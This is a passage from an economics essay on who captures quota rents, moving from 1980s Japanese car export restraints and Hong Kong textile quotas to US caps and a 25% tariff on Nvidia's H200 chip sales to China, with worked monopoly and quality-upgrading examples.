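Berry and colleagues' published estimates put the loss to American consumers at about $13 billion and the gain to American carmakers at about $10 billion, for a net national loss of about $3 billion. These estimates are very uncertain. Atsumi gives standard errors of about $7 billion for the carmakers' gain and $7.5 billion for the net loss, so the data can't rule out a small national gain.

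An earlier draft of the paper, summarized by Feenstra, estimated that a tariff cutting imports by the same amount would have raised $14.5 billion in revenue. After subtracting the restraint's net loss of $2 billion, the country would have been $12.5 billion better off than under free trade. The published paper lowered that gain to $8.3 billion, with an equally large standard error. By the same arithmetic, the US government gave up about $11 billion in revenue by asking Japan to administer the limit.

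The $11 billion was not Japanese carmakers' net gain, because they collected more on each car but sold fewer cars. In the draft, the rents almost made up for the lost sales, and Japanese profits fell slightly. Rysman summarizes the published version as finding that profits rose. A company that holds every permit and collects the whole rent can still earn about the same profit as it did before the quota.

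The carmakers that gained most clearly were European companies, which the quota did not cover. They raised their American prices by about a third, according to a 1988 study by Elias Dinopoulos and Mordechai Kreinin. On their figures, as Atsumi reports them, the United States lost $2.3 billion to Japan and $1.5 billion to Europe in 1982. By 1984 the loss to Europe had grown to $3.4 billion, against $2.4 billion to Japan. Europe's gain was not quota rent in the strict sense, since European carmakers needed no permits. But it came from the same buyers for the same reason, and counting only permit holders' gains would leave out more than half of the 1984 loss.

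Estimates of what the restraint cost consumers differ a good deal. *The cost of the voluntary export restraint of Japanese automobile exports* puts it at $8.9 billion for 1981 to 1984. American Compass's *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit*, which defends the restraint because it brought Japanese factories to the United States, gives $5.1 billion for the same years.

### Suppliers and dealers

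Suppliers can also capture part of a carmaker's rent. In *Windfall Profits and Vertical Relationships*, Ries (1993) used an event study to test whether the share prices of seven Japanese carmakers and 69 of their suppliers moved unusually when news about the 1981 agreement came out. The restraint raised the carmakers' profits, but only large suppliers and those providing specialized parts or services seem to have shared the gain.

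The likely reason is bargaining power. A carmaker can replace a supplier of ordinary bolts, so that supplier can't charge more just because the carmaker is doing well. The only maker of a specialized part has more leverage because replacing it is slow and costly.

Ries's result for carmakers is hard to reconcile with Berry and colleagues' finding that the restraint had no effect on car prices in 1981, but the two may be measuring different things. Share prices reflect expected profits over many years, and how they respond to a policy also depends on what investors had feared. In early 1981, investors had reason to fear the Senate bill, which would have allowed about 200,000 fewer cars than the restraint did, so shares could have risen because investors were relieved to get the looser limit.

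American dealers also captured some of the rents. When a manufacturer keeps its list price below what buyers will pay, its dealers can charge the difference. According to WardsAuto, a trade publication, dealers of Japanese cars made more money while supply was short.

### Why might sellers welcome a cap?

Whether exporters gain depends on how they competed before the cap, and Feenstra sets out three cases. When many small exporters each take the market price as given, a cap restricts supply and raises the price as a cartel would, so they gain unless it is so tight that lost sales outweigh the higher price. A monopolist always loses from a cap that binds, because it had already chosen the most profitable quantity. With a few rival sellers, a cap can raise all of their profits even if it barely reduces trade.

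Richard Harris worked out the last case in *Why Voluntary Export Restraints Are 'Voluntary'* (1985). Suppose one American and one Japanese carmaker sell similar cars. Let each company's margin, its price minus the cost of making the car, be m, in hundreds of dollars. Its sales, in thousands of cars, are

sales = 90 − 2 × (own margin) + (rival's margin)

Without a cap, each company's best margin is $3,000 per car. Each sells 60,000 cars and earns $180 million. If the American company raised its price, it would lose customers to its rival.

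Now the Japanese government limits its company to 60,000 cars, the number it was already selling. If the American company raises its price, the Japanese one can't serve the customers who switch. Its best response is to raise its own price until orders fall back to 60,000. The American company knows this and raises its price further than it would without the limit.

| | No cap | Cap of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
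| American margin | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| American sales | 60,000 | 52,500 |
| American profit | $180 million | $183.75 million |
| Japanese margin | $3,000 | $3,250 |
| Japanese sales | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Japanese profit | $180 million | $195 million |

Both companies gain at car buyers' expense. A cap normally has no effect unless it is below the quantity that would be traded anyway. This one has an effect without reducing Japanese sales, because it stops the Japanese company from taking customers from its rival.

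The result requires that the products be substitutes, that companies compete by setting prices, and that the cap not be too tight. If companies instead commit to quantities, a cap at the old sales level changes nothing. With a cap of 40,000 cars, the Japanese company in the example would earn $177 million, less than with no cap, while its American rival's profit would rise to $220 million. Harris also assumes that the American company sets its price first. Krishna's *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices* (1989) has both companies set their prices at the same time. The American company then has no single best price, since it would want to undercut a Japanese company that had already raised its own. It switches unpredictably between a high price and a low one, but both companies still earn more on average than without the cap.

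Japan's first limit was only 7.7% below previous exports, within the range where this theory predicts gains for both sides. The rise in European prices also fits the theory. European companies' costs had probably not jumped, but they had less reason to keep prices down once Japanese rivals could no longer expand. As Feenstra says, this evidence is indirect, because nobody had directly measured how the companies were competing.

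The politics only partly fit the view that Japanese carmakers gained from the restraint. Nelson writes that MITI and the Japanese industry supported some restraint from early on, and that the industry mainly worried about American antitrust law. Carmakers could have faced prosecution for agreeing among themselves to sell fewer cars, so they wanted Washington to commit publicly to the number. He also finds it unsurprising that Japan kept the restraint in 1985, with about $2 billion in rents at stake. Yet Takashi Ishihara, who led the Japanese carmakers' association, had heatedly condemned the restraint in earlier years, according to Jameson and colleagues. He was milder about a later extension, saying the industry realized that a growing trade imbalance would cause more political trouble. In its own company history, Toyota complains that the limit shut it out of growing demand, and all the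 smaller exporters wanted to sell more. Companies that still expected to grow had more to lose from a fixed share.

A country may not gain from an export restraint even if its exporting companies do. De Melo and Winters, in *Do Exporters Gain from VERs?*, studied Taiwan's leather footwear under an American restraint. A cap pushes workers and capital out of an industry where they were most productive, and the resulting loss can exceed the rent.

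### Hong Kong's market in quotas

MITI fixed each carmaker's share, so economists had to infer the value of an extra permit from car prices. Hong Kong's textile export quotas under the Multifibre Arrangement, by contrast, could be traded. The government gave most of them free to companies that had shipped the same goods before, and a holder could use its quota, lend it to another exporter for the season or sell it permanently. Brokers matched buyers and sellers, and the price they arranged directly measured the quota's shadow price.

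When companies can trade export rights, a different company may make the goods, but the company first given the rights still profits from them. Suppose an old company holds the right to export 100,000 shirts and a newer one can make them for $1 less each. If the right is worth $2 a shirt to the old company and $3 to the new one, they can agree on a price in between. The newer company then makes the shirts, and the old one collects at least $200,000 because it exported in the past. Some quota holders could live off this income without making any clothes.

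Economists used these license prices to measure the rent, usually assuming that Hong Kong kept all of it. Krishna, Refik Erzan and Ling Hui Tan tested this assumption in *Rent Sharing in the Multi-Fibre Arrangement* (1994). If buyers compete, the American price of a garment should equal the Hong Kong price plus shipping, the tariff and the price of the license. They found that American prices were higher, and interpreted the difference as the part of the rent that American buyers kept. Large retail chains and importers placed big orders and could take them elsewhere, so an exporter with a quota might have to accept less than the full scarcity price. The license then sold for less too, because it was worth only what its holder could get from the buyer.

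The comparison works only if American and Hong Kong garments are alike. If the American ones were better made or arrived in shops sooner, they would cost more even if Hong Kong kept all the rent. Krishna and Tan developed the argument in their book *Rags and Riches* (1998), which covers several exporting countries. It seems safe to conclude that license prices set a lower bound on the rent and that powerful buyers can get some of the rest, but how much they got is less certain.

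### Spending money to win the permits

Anne Krueger argued in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) that companies may use up much of a quota's rent competing for licenses, so that only part of it is transferred from one group to another. If a license is valuable, companies will spend money to get it, for example by hiring lobbyists and sending staff to wait at ministries. In India, where some licenses for imported materials depended on a company's capacity, a manufacturer could have good reason to expand a factory that was already partly idle. These efforts use labor and capital but produce no additional goods.

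Krueger reasoned that if anyone can compete for the rent, people will keep entering until the cost of competing equals the expected gain. The whole rent then becomes a social loss, on top of the lost gains from trade. In the worked example of a chip market with a cap of 600,000 chips, this would raise the total loss from $4.5 billion to $13.5 billion.

Krueger estimated that rents in India in 1964 totaled 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3% of national income. Import licenses accounted for about 10.3 billion rupees of that total. For Turkey in 1968, she estimated that rents from import licenses alone were about 15% of national output.

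People often cite these percentages as the cost of rent-seeking, but they measure the size of the prize. Krueger did not observe what companies spent to win it. A simple model by Gordon Tullock, published in 1980, shows how much this matters. Suppose n identical companies compete for a rent R, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each then spends

R × (n − 1) / n²

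and together they spend R × (n − 1) / n. Two companies competing for $2 billion would use up $1 billion, and ten would use up $1.8 billion. With few contestants, a large part of the rent survives. A bribe is also a transfer to an official rather than a waste of resources, although Krueger pointed out that people may then spend years competing for the official's job.

How a government allocates permits affects the waste more than the size of the rent does. MITI based its first car allocations on exports in 1979 and 1980, which no company could change by the time the limit was announced. It based later allocations loosely on current market share. If Berry and colleagues are right about the early 1980s, Japanese carmakers shipped cars into a recession partly to defend their future quotas, and so spent some of the later rent before they collected it.

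## Who captures the rents when AI chips are capped?

A binding cap on sales to China would probably lower Nvidia's profits, although it would raise exporters' profits if the industry consisted of many small competing firms. Nvidia already charges far more than its chips cost to make, so extra scarcity adds little. It still earns more under a cap than under a ban, which helps explain why it accepted a 25% charge on H200 sales. Beijing and the Chinese companies that receive licensed chips can also take part of the rent.

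### One seller instead of many

In the worked example, Chinese demand followed the line P = 50 − Q/40, with the price in thousands of dollars and the quantity in thousands of chips. Many competing sellers could supply chips at $20,000 each. Suppose now that a single company makes all the chips at the same cost. To sell more, it has to lower its price for every buyer. Its revenue is P × Q, or 50Q − Q²/40, so an extra chip adds only 50 − Q/20 to revenue. The company expands until that figure falls to the cost of a chip:

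50 − Q/20 = 20, which gives Q = 600

The monopolist sells 600,000 chips at $35,000 each and earns a profit of $9 billion. It has restricted its own supply to the level that a cap of 600,000 would impose on competing sellers.

| Chips allowed | Monopolist's price | Monopolist's profit | Competing sellers' price | Competing sellers' profit, if they hold the permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $35,000 | $9 billion | $20,000 | $0 |
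| 600,000 | $35,000 | $9 billion | $35,000 | $9 billion |
| 300,000 | $42,500 | $6.75 billion | $42,500 | $6.75 billion |

(Profit here means anything beyond the ordinary profit that the $20,000 cost includes.)

A cap of 600,000 chips has no effect on the monopolist. A cap of 300,000 costs it $2.25 billion, because earning $7,500 more on each chip it still sells doesn't make up for the lost sales. If competing firms sold the chips instead, they would gain $6.75 billion from the same cap and might well lobby for it.

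A fee also stops being equivalent to a cap when the seller is a monopolist. With competing sellers, a $15,000 fee on each chip led to the same price and volume as a cap of 600,000 chips. A monopolist adds the fee to its costs, which rise to $35,000 per chip, and cuts its sales from 600,000 to 300,000. Under the cap, it still sells 600,000.

Jagdish Bhagwati set out the general problem in *On the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas* (1965), three years before the paper on monopolies. He showed that a tariff and a quota that allow the same imports are certain to have the same effect only if foreign suppliers, domestic producers and quota holders all face competition. His best-known case has a monopolist in the importing country. Under a tariff, it can't charge more than the world price plus the tariff, because its customers would switch to imports. Under a quota, imports can't grow, so it can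 raise its price without losing all its customers. In the chip trade the monopolist is on the exporting side, but the equivalence similarly fails because a company that sets its own price responds differently to a limit on quantity than to a charge.

### How close is Nvidia to a monopolist?

Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75% for the year to January 2025. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, so on average its products sold for about four times what they cost to make. Competing sellers of a standard product couldn't sustain such prices for long. The margin overstates Nvidia's overall rent because part of it pays for chip design and software, which cost billions of dollars before the first sale. But Nvidia has to pay those costs whether or not it sells in China, so nearly the whole margin on an extra sale there is profit.

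The $20,000 cost in the worked example is therefore too high for Nvidia, at least when there is spare factory capacity. Epoch AI estimated that the newer B200 cost about $6,400. An H200 probably costs no more, since it has one large piece of silicon and the B200 has two. The memory shortage may have raised the cost of both. With a cost of $6,000 and the same demand line, a monopolist would sell 880,000 chips at $28,000. That price falls within Epoch AI's range of $22,000 to $30,000 for Hopper chips, but this is partly luck because the demand line is invented. At this lower cost, a cap of 300,000 would reduce the seller's profit from $19.4 billion to about $11 billion. A seller with a larger margin loses more on each sale that the cap prevents.

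None of Nvidia's rivals could quickly replace it in China. The American cap limits AMD to around 31,000 MI325Xs, and CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would make chips equal to only 390,000 H200s in 2026. That estimate averages two very different forecasts of Huawei's output, the lower of which assumes that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory holds back production.

Suppose that, in the example, rivals like these supply 200,000 chips at any price because they can't make more. The large seller faces the remaining demand, P = 45 − Q/40. At a cost of $20,000 per chip, it sells 500,000 chips at $32,500 each and earns $6.25 billion. If a government then caps only that seller at 300,000 chips, the price rises to $37,500. The seller's profit falls by $1 billion, and its rivals gain $1 billion on chips they would have sold anyway. European carmakers gained from Japan's limits on its car exports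 in the same way.

The American cap could also weaken competition between Nvidia and AMD. In Harris's model of the car trade, a company can raise its price more safely if a cap stops its rival from taking the customers who leave. AMD's ceiling is about 4% of Nvidia's, so if BIS enforced it, Nvidia could lose few Chinese customers to AMD and would face a greater threat from Huawei.

Prices in China confirm that chips are scarce but are weaker evidence of what Nvidia earns. *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that an October 2026 procurement notice from Northwestern Polytechnical University listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. That is a little over $60,000, at least twice Epoch AI's estimate of the 2025 price. A quote for a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year. But the notice doesn't confirm delivery, and the university is on an American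 trade blacklist, so its supplier could charge extra for the legal risk. Markups are larger for chips that Washington bans outright. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. Those markups go mainly to the people who get the chips into China.

Nvidia is therefore much closer to the monopolist than to the competing sellers. The cap has not been binding so far, so nobody has been able to measure the loss directly. The main uncertainty is how much a lost Chinese sale is worth when other customers are waiting.

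### When the factories are full

If a factory has spare capacity, losing a Chinese order costs the seller the whole margin on it. If the factory is full, the seller can use the same capacity for another customer and loses only the difference between the two margins.

Suppose other customers would pay $30,000 for any chip that the monopolist in the example doesn't send to China. Each chip sent to China then costs the monopolist $30,000 in lost revenue, whatever it cost to make. The monopolist would sell 400,000 chips in China at $40,000 each, earning $4 billion more than it could by selling them elsewhere. A cap of 300,000 would reduce that gain to $3.75 billion.

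| Price other customers would pay | Preferred sales to China | Cost to the seller of a 300,000 cap | Cost to the seller of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None available (spare capacity) | 600,000 | $2.25 billion | $9 billion |
| $30,000 | 400,000 | $0.25 billion | $4 billion |
| $40,000 | 200,000 | $0 | $1 billion |

If demand elsewhere is strong enough, the cap stops binding because the seller prefers to send its chips to other customers. A worldwide boom can therefore reduce the profit Nvidia loses to a cap on exports to China just when Chinese buyers are most eager.

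The shortages were severe when Washington issued the cap. The American memory maker Micron, for example, could meet only half to two-thirds of its main customers' demand, according to CNAS.

Nvidia's choice also depends on which input is scarce, because making one more B200 would rarely mean making exactly one fewer H200. Suppose, using invented figures, that the margin is $20,000 on an H200 and $30,000 on a B200. The B200 needs two large pieces of silicon and the H200 needs one, so if silicon is short, Nvidia earns more by making H200s. But the B200 carries 192 gigabytes of memory and the H200 carries 141. If memory is short, Nvidia earns more by making B200s, at about $156 per gigabyte compared with about $142 for the H200. A shift in the bottleneck could therefore change Nvidia's interest in the Chinese market without any change in policy.

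Keeping finished chips out of China, by contrast, doesn't free any factory capacity. Nvidia had a large stock of H200s, which it can sell elsewhere only to customers who want an older chip. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) notes that Nvidia wrote down $400 million of excess H200 inventory in the quarter it reported in August. Companies write down stock when they no longer expect to recover its cost, so the prospects for selling at least some of these chips outside China looked poor. If a cap blocked a sale to China, Nvidia would lose most of the margin on a chip from that stock, but perhaps very little on an H200 that it hadn't yet made.

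### Washington's 15%

In the spring of 2025, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. The administration reversed the decision that summer. News organizations reported in August that Nvidia and AMD had agreed in return to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

Nvidia never paid the 15%, according to sworn testimony that its general counsel, Tim Teter, gave to two House committees on December 2, 2026. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) quotes Teter saying the administration had "expressed an intent or expectation" to receive it. Nvidia refused because no statute or regulation required the payment. It had also shipped few H20s under the arrangement. Teter could speak only for Nvidia, so his testimony doesn't settle what AMD paid.

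Teter cited two legal obstacles. The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the licensing system, doesn't allow the government to charge a fee for considering a license application, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government may charge exporters for a service, but the Supreme Court has kept that exception narrow. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exports because the charge rose with the value of the cargo rather than with the exporter's use of the harbor. A 15% share of revenue would have had the same defect.

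### A tariff on chips that are leaving

For the H200, the administration used an import tariff instead. President Trump imposed it on January 14, 2026, at 25% on certain AI chips, under a law that lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. Chips bound for China have to pass through the United States for testing, so the importer owes the tariff when they arrive. CNAS suggests that the testing requirement might be a way around the constitutional ban on export taxes.

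The tariff's details fit that reading. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that it covers only two narrow performance ranges. The H200 falls in the first, which has a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The MI325X falls in the second, which has a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. Chips for American data centers, research, startups and several other domestic uses are exempt. Companies that bring covered chips into the United States and then sell them abroad must pay the tariff, even if the customer is not in China.

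A court might still treat the 25% charge as an export tax, since the government requires the chips to be imported and then exempts most of those that stay in the country. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the charge a licensing fee for inspecting the technology, according to BigGo Finance. But on a $25,000 chip it would come to $6,250, which is hard to justify as the price of a test, especially when a lab may test only a sample from each batch. The companies with the clearest grounds to sue also need licenses from the government, so they seem unlikely to sue.

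Trump and Huang bargained directly over the rate. According to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026), Huang told the House committees on December 1 that Trump had opened at 50% and that he had countered with 15% before Trump decided on 25%. Teter recalled Trump asking how charges of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25% would affect the business, and Huang explaining the consequences. Huang knew Nvidia's costs and customers far better than Trump did, and he had an obvious reason to stress the harm a high rate would do.

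Nvidia's alternative was to sell nothing. In the monopoly example with a cost of $20,000, a seller in that position would accept any charge below 60%, because it could still find a price that covers its costs. Huang told the committees that access to China was "a big gift" and put the market Nvidia had left at about $100 billion a year. The H200 policy allows much less. Selling all 850,000 chips under the estimated ceiling at $25,000 each would bring in about $21 billion, and Nvidia could earn that only once because the ceiling is a running total.

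### Who pays the 25%?

Who bears a government charge on each chip depends on whether the cap is binding. With a cost of $20,000 per chip and a binding cap of 300,000 chips, the monopolist sells all 300,000 at $42,500 each with or without the charge, because that is the price at which buyers want exactly that many. The government collects $10,625 per chip, or about $3.2 billion in total, and the seller's profit falls from $6.75 billion to about $3.6 billion.

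The charge leaves the seller 75 cents of each dollar that buyers pay, so the seller needs $26,667 to cover a cost of $20,000. Without a cap, it therefore behaves as if its cost had risen by a third. Sales fall from 600,000 chips to about 467,000, and the price rises from $35,000 to about $38,300. Buyers bear roughly a third of the charge and the seller bears the rest.

The seller's cost also determines how much money a high rate raises:

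| Charge | Chips sold at a $20,000 cost | Government revenue | Seller's profit | Chips sold at a $6,000 cost | Government revenue | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600,000 | $0 | $9.0 billion | 880,000 | $0 | $19.4 billion |
| 15% | 529,000 | $2.9 billion | $6.0 billion | 859,000 | $3.7 billion | $15.7 billion |
| 25% | 467,000 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | 840,000 | $6.1 billion | $13.2 billion |
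| 50% | 200,000 | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 760,000 | $11.8 billion | $7.2 billion |

If the cost is $20,000, Trump's opening rate of 50% raises almost no more revenue than 25% and eliminates most of the seller's profit. If the cost is $6,000, 50% nearly doubles the revenue and still leaves the seller with $7.2 billion. Huang told the committees that Nvidia would find it very difficult to make a profit at 50%. That is doubtful on production costs alone, because half of a $25,000 price is $12,500, about twice what an H200 probably costs to make. The claim is more plausible for new chips if other customers are competing for the same factory space. If those customers would pay $30,000, the seller needs $40,000 from a Chinese buyer to keep as much after a 25% charge, and $60,000 after a 50% charge.

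Unlike a share of revenue, a share of profit would not change the monopolist's most profitable price. If the government took 25% of the profit, the price would still be $35,000, sales would stay at 600,000, and the government would collect $2.25 billion. Cameron reports that Trump has said publicly that he has thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia. A stake would entitle the government to a share of Nvidia's worldwide profits without discouraging sales to China in particular.

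### What has Washington collected?

Neither the government nor Nvidia appears to have published the amount. At 25%, the duty on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October 25 would be about $600 million. Sales in the previous quarter were under 1% of data-center revenue, so they would add at most a few hundred million dollars.

That estimate assumes customs officers apply the tariff to the price Chinese buyers pay. If they used the price Nvidia pays its manufacturers, the duty could be about a quarter as much. The duty could also be higher, because importers owe the tariff when chips enter the country, which may be long before anyone buys them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carries a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. If all of them had passed through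 the United States, valued at $25,000 each, the duty would be $3.75 billion.

However, the Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, because 600,000 chips would have brought in more than $13 billion even at $22,000 each. Nvidia may still own most of them, some may have arrived by other routes, or the estimate may be wrong. A reasonable guess for the duty on the chips Nvidia has recorded as sold is $600 million to $900 million. Full use of the cap would raise roughly $5 billion in duty.

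### How Beijing can take some of it back

An importing country can use a tariff to capture part of a foreign monopolist's profit, as James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed in the early 1980s. Suppose China charged $5,000 on each chip in the monopoly example, with the cost at $20,000 and no American cap or charge. The seller would raise its price by only $2,500, to $37,500, and sell 500,000 chips. Chinese buyers would lose about $1.4 billion, but their government would collect $2.5 billion, leaving the country $1.1 billion better off. The seller's profit would fall by $2.75 billion.

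Beijing has limited purchases instead, and a limit alone doesn't recover the rent. If China allowed in only 300,000 chips and left buyers to compete for them, the monopolist would raise its price to $42,500, leaving Chinese buyers worse off than without the limit. To get a better price, officials would have to bargain for all the buyers together or make approval depend on the price. The conditions in news reports so far concern how many chips a company may buy, why it needs them and where it puts them.

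If Beijing did bargain over the price, the American charge would limit how low it could push it. When Washington takes a quarter, a seller that needs $20,000 per chip must charge at least $26,667. If other customers would pay $30,000, the minimum rises to $40,000, and a deal becomes much harder to reach. The more of the rent one government takes, the less is left for the other, and if together they demand too much, the sale doesn't happen. That could be one reason Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

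Beijing's bargaining position is stronger after the chips have been made and shipped. Before Nvidia makes a chip, it can use the factory space for something else. Once the chip is in a Hong Kong warehouse, it no longer can, and whoever paid the tariff has probably lost that money too, so the chip's owner would accept a lower price than it would have demanded at the start. If Nvidia owns most of the 600,000 chips, delay weakens Nvidia's position. If Chinese companies have already bought them, Beijing is making its own companies bear the cost of the delay.

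Beijing may care more about bargaining leverage and helping Huawei than about the price of an H200. CNAS argued in January that Beijing's ambiguous restrictions gave it leverage before a planned summit with Trump and helped Huawei by keeping demand for American chips uncertain. Beijing can put pressure on Nvidia in other ways too. Bardella (2026), in *THE AGENDA*, reports that Teter linked the quieting of a Chinese antitrust inquiry into Nvidia to US-China trade talks. Such concessions have value to the companies and governments involved, but no estimate of quota rent includes them.

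### What a license is worth to a buyer

BIS licenses name the Chinese customer, and most of the best-known buyers got allotments of 75,000 chips from each seller. The government charged them nothing for these allotments. The value of an allotment depends on the seller's price. If a monopolist facing a 300,000-chip cap raises its price to $42,500, that price equals the market value of a chip. If it keeps its price at $35,000, each chip is worth at least $7,500 more than the buyer pays, so an allotment of 75,000 is worth at least $562.5 million.

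Nvidia may have reasons to leave some of this money to its customers. ByteDance and Tencent could become very large buyers if the rules loosen, and a steep price rise would give them another reason to switch to Huawei. Japanese carmakers faced a similar choice in the 1980s, and their American dealers collected part of the gap between what the carmakers charged and what buyers would pay.

Suppose that ByteDance paid $30,000 for each of the roughly 10,000 H200s it had received by August, and that each was worth $60,000, as one might infer from the university's notice. The chips would have been worth $300 million more than ByteDance paid. That estimate is probably too high, because a reseller's price for two cards is a poor guide to the value of thousands. ByteDance also can't freely resell chips that BIS licensed for its own use. It can benefit by using them or, if it tells the exporter who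 the remote users are, by renting out their computing power.

Free allotments give companies another reason to inflate their applications. If buyers can't trade the chips, free allotments also leave some with companies that value them less than others would. Suppose one more chip would be worth $45,000 to Tencent and $25,000 to DiDi, the taxi-hailing company. Moving a chip from DiDi to Tencent would create $20,000 of value. Hong Kong's textile exporters could have arranged such a deal through a broker, but Chinese chip buyers would need a new American license and Beijing's approval.

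## Do caps push buyers toward premium chips?

A cap that counts chips should push buyers toward the most powerful chips it allows, since a company limited to 1,000 chips has good reason to choose the best ones. Economists call this quality upgrading and have found it in cars, steel and clothing, though not in every market they have studied. The American cap on sales to China gives buyers less scope to upgrade than most earlier quotas did, because it counts each product separately, and the 2026 orders show no clear sign of upgrading.

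### Why the better chip becomes relatively cheaper

Suppose a weak chip costs $10,000 to supply and a strong one costs $20,000, and one permit covers a chip of either kind. If a permit is worth $15,000, the prices become $25,000 and $35,000. The strong chip then costs 1.4 times as much as the weak one, down from twice as much.

The argument goes back to Falvey's *The Composition of Trade within Import-restricted Product Categories* (1979). The premium must be the same dollar amount on both chips as long as permit holders can choose which one to ship. If the strong chip earned $18,000 above its cost and the weak one only $12,000, permit holders would ship more strong chips and fewer weak ones until the premiums were equal.

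For some buyers, this changes which chip is the better deal. Take a company for which a strong chip does 1.8 times as much work as a weak one. Without a cap, each unit of work costs $10,000 on weak chips and about $11,100 on strong ones, so the company buys weak chips. Under the cap, it costs $25,000 on weak chips and about $19,400 on strong ones, so the company switches. Any buyer who values a strong chip at between 1.4 and 2 weak ones also switches.

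A percentage charge doesn't push buyers toward better chips. At 75%, the prices would be $17,500 and $35,000, so the stronger chip would still cost twice as much as the weaker one. Washington's 25% tariff therefore doesn't favor better chips by itself. A flat fee of $15,000 per chip would favor them just as the cap does.

Upgrading also weakens a cap meant to limit computing power. Suppose that without a cap, Chinese buyers would buy 600,000 weak chips with a TPP of 8,000 each and 600,000 strong ones with a TPP of 16,000 each. A cap of 600,000 chips halves the number they can buy, but if they use every permit for a strong chip, the total computing power they buy falls by only a third.

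### When the seller redesigns the product

Sellers can also respond by improving the product itself. Feenstra (1993), in *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, derived the rule that a profit-maximizing company follows under a cap on units:

(1/f) × (df/dz) = (dg/dz) / (λ + g)

Here z is the amount of some feature, such as a car's horsepower or a chip's speed. The service a buyer gets from one unit is f, and the cost of making that unit is g. Both depend on z, so df/dz and dg/dz are the extra service and cost from a little more of the feature. The symbol λ is the shadow price of the cap.

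The left side is the percentage gain in service from a little more of the feature. The right side is the extra cost as a percentage of the whole cost of a unit, including the permit it uses up. Without a cap, λ is zero, and the company improves its product until another 1% of service would add 1% to the production cost. A cap makes λ positive, which lowers the right side. The same improvement now adds a smaller percentage to the whole cost than to the service, so the company keeps improving the product until diminishing returns make the two sides equal again. A larger λ leads to a larger improvement.

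For example, suppose a chip of speed z provides service in proportion to its speed and costs 5 + 5z² thousand dollars to make. Without a cap, the cost per unit of speed is lowest at a speed of 1, where the chip costs $10,000. Making it 1% faster would add about $100, or 1% of the cost. If the cap adds a shadow price of $15,000 per chip, the total cost of this chip rises to $25,000, and the same $100 is only 0.4% of it. The best speed is now 2. A chip of that speed costs $25,000 to make and $40,000 including the shadow price, or $20,000 per unit of speed, compared with $25,000 for the original design.

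A percentage tariff multiplies g and dg/dz by the same factor, which cancels out, so the design doesn't change.

The rule makes the strong assumption that a better product is equivalent to more of the ordinary one. For example, a car that provides 20% more service must be worth exactly 1.2 ordinary cars to every buyer. This is fairly realistic for raw computing power, because a data center can often use two weak chips in place of one strong one. It is less realistic for memory and for the links between chips, which some buyers need much more than others.

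### A monopolist may lower quality

Krishna (1985), in *Tariffs vs. Quotas with Endogenous Quality*, drops that assumption and looks at a foreign monopolist that sells one version to everybody. The monopolist sets its price, and therefore its quality, to suit the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to pay. A cap removes that buyer from the market. The monopolist then raises quality for the remaining buyers if the buyer it lost cared less about quality than the average buyer, and lowers it if that buyer cared more.

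An example with chips might look like this. A monopolist can make a chip for $20,000, or for $24,000 with extra memory. There are two groups of 300,000 buyers each:

| | Pays for the basic chip | Pays with extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | $40,000 | $42,000 |
| App companies | $30,000 | $36,000 |

Without a cap, the monopolist's best plan is to include the memory and sell to both groups at $36,000, for a profit of $7.2 billion. Under a cap of 300,000 chips, it sells only to the AI developers. It leaves the memory out because they would pay only $2,000 for it and it costs $4,000 to add.

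Krishna also finds that the change in quality by itself benefits the importing country, whether quality rises or falls. A monopolist that designs for the marginal buyer gives everyone else too little quality or too much, and the cap moves quality closer to what the average buyer wants. But in Feenstra's model, the uncapped quality is already right, so any upgrading is wasteful.

Nvidia is close to a monopolist, but it sells several versions of its chips, so Krishna's result applies only loosely. The result would matter most if Nvidia designed a single chip for China.

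### Japanese cars

The restraint on Japanese car exports let economists compare a quota directly with a percentage tariff, because Japan's compact trucks faced the tariff instead. If Falvey's argument is right, there should have been upgrading in cars but not in trucks. Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, found substantial upgrading in cars between 1979 and 1985 and an ambiguous change in trucks.

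His 1993 paper gives the yearly figures. The quality index combines weight, width, height, horsepower, transmission type, power steering and air conditioning, each weighted by how much it adds to a car's price. The premium is his estimate of how much the restraint added to a car's price.

| Year | Rise in quality | Premium per car |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.3% | none |
| 1981 | 7.4% | $434 |
| 1982 | 5.0% | $707 |
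| 1983 | 4.1% | $1,085 |
| 1984 | 3.4% | $1,096 |
| 1985 | 3.7% | $256 |

From 1980 to 1985, car prices rose by 49% and quality by about 26%. Buyers also moved toward more expensive models. Including that shift, the quality of the average car sold rose by 31%.

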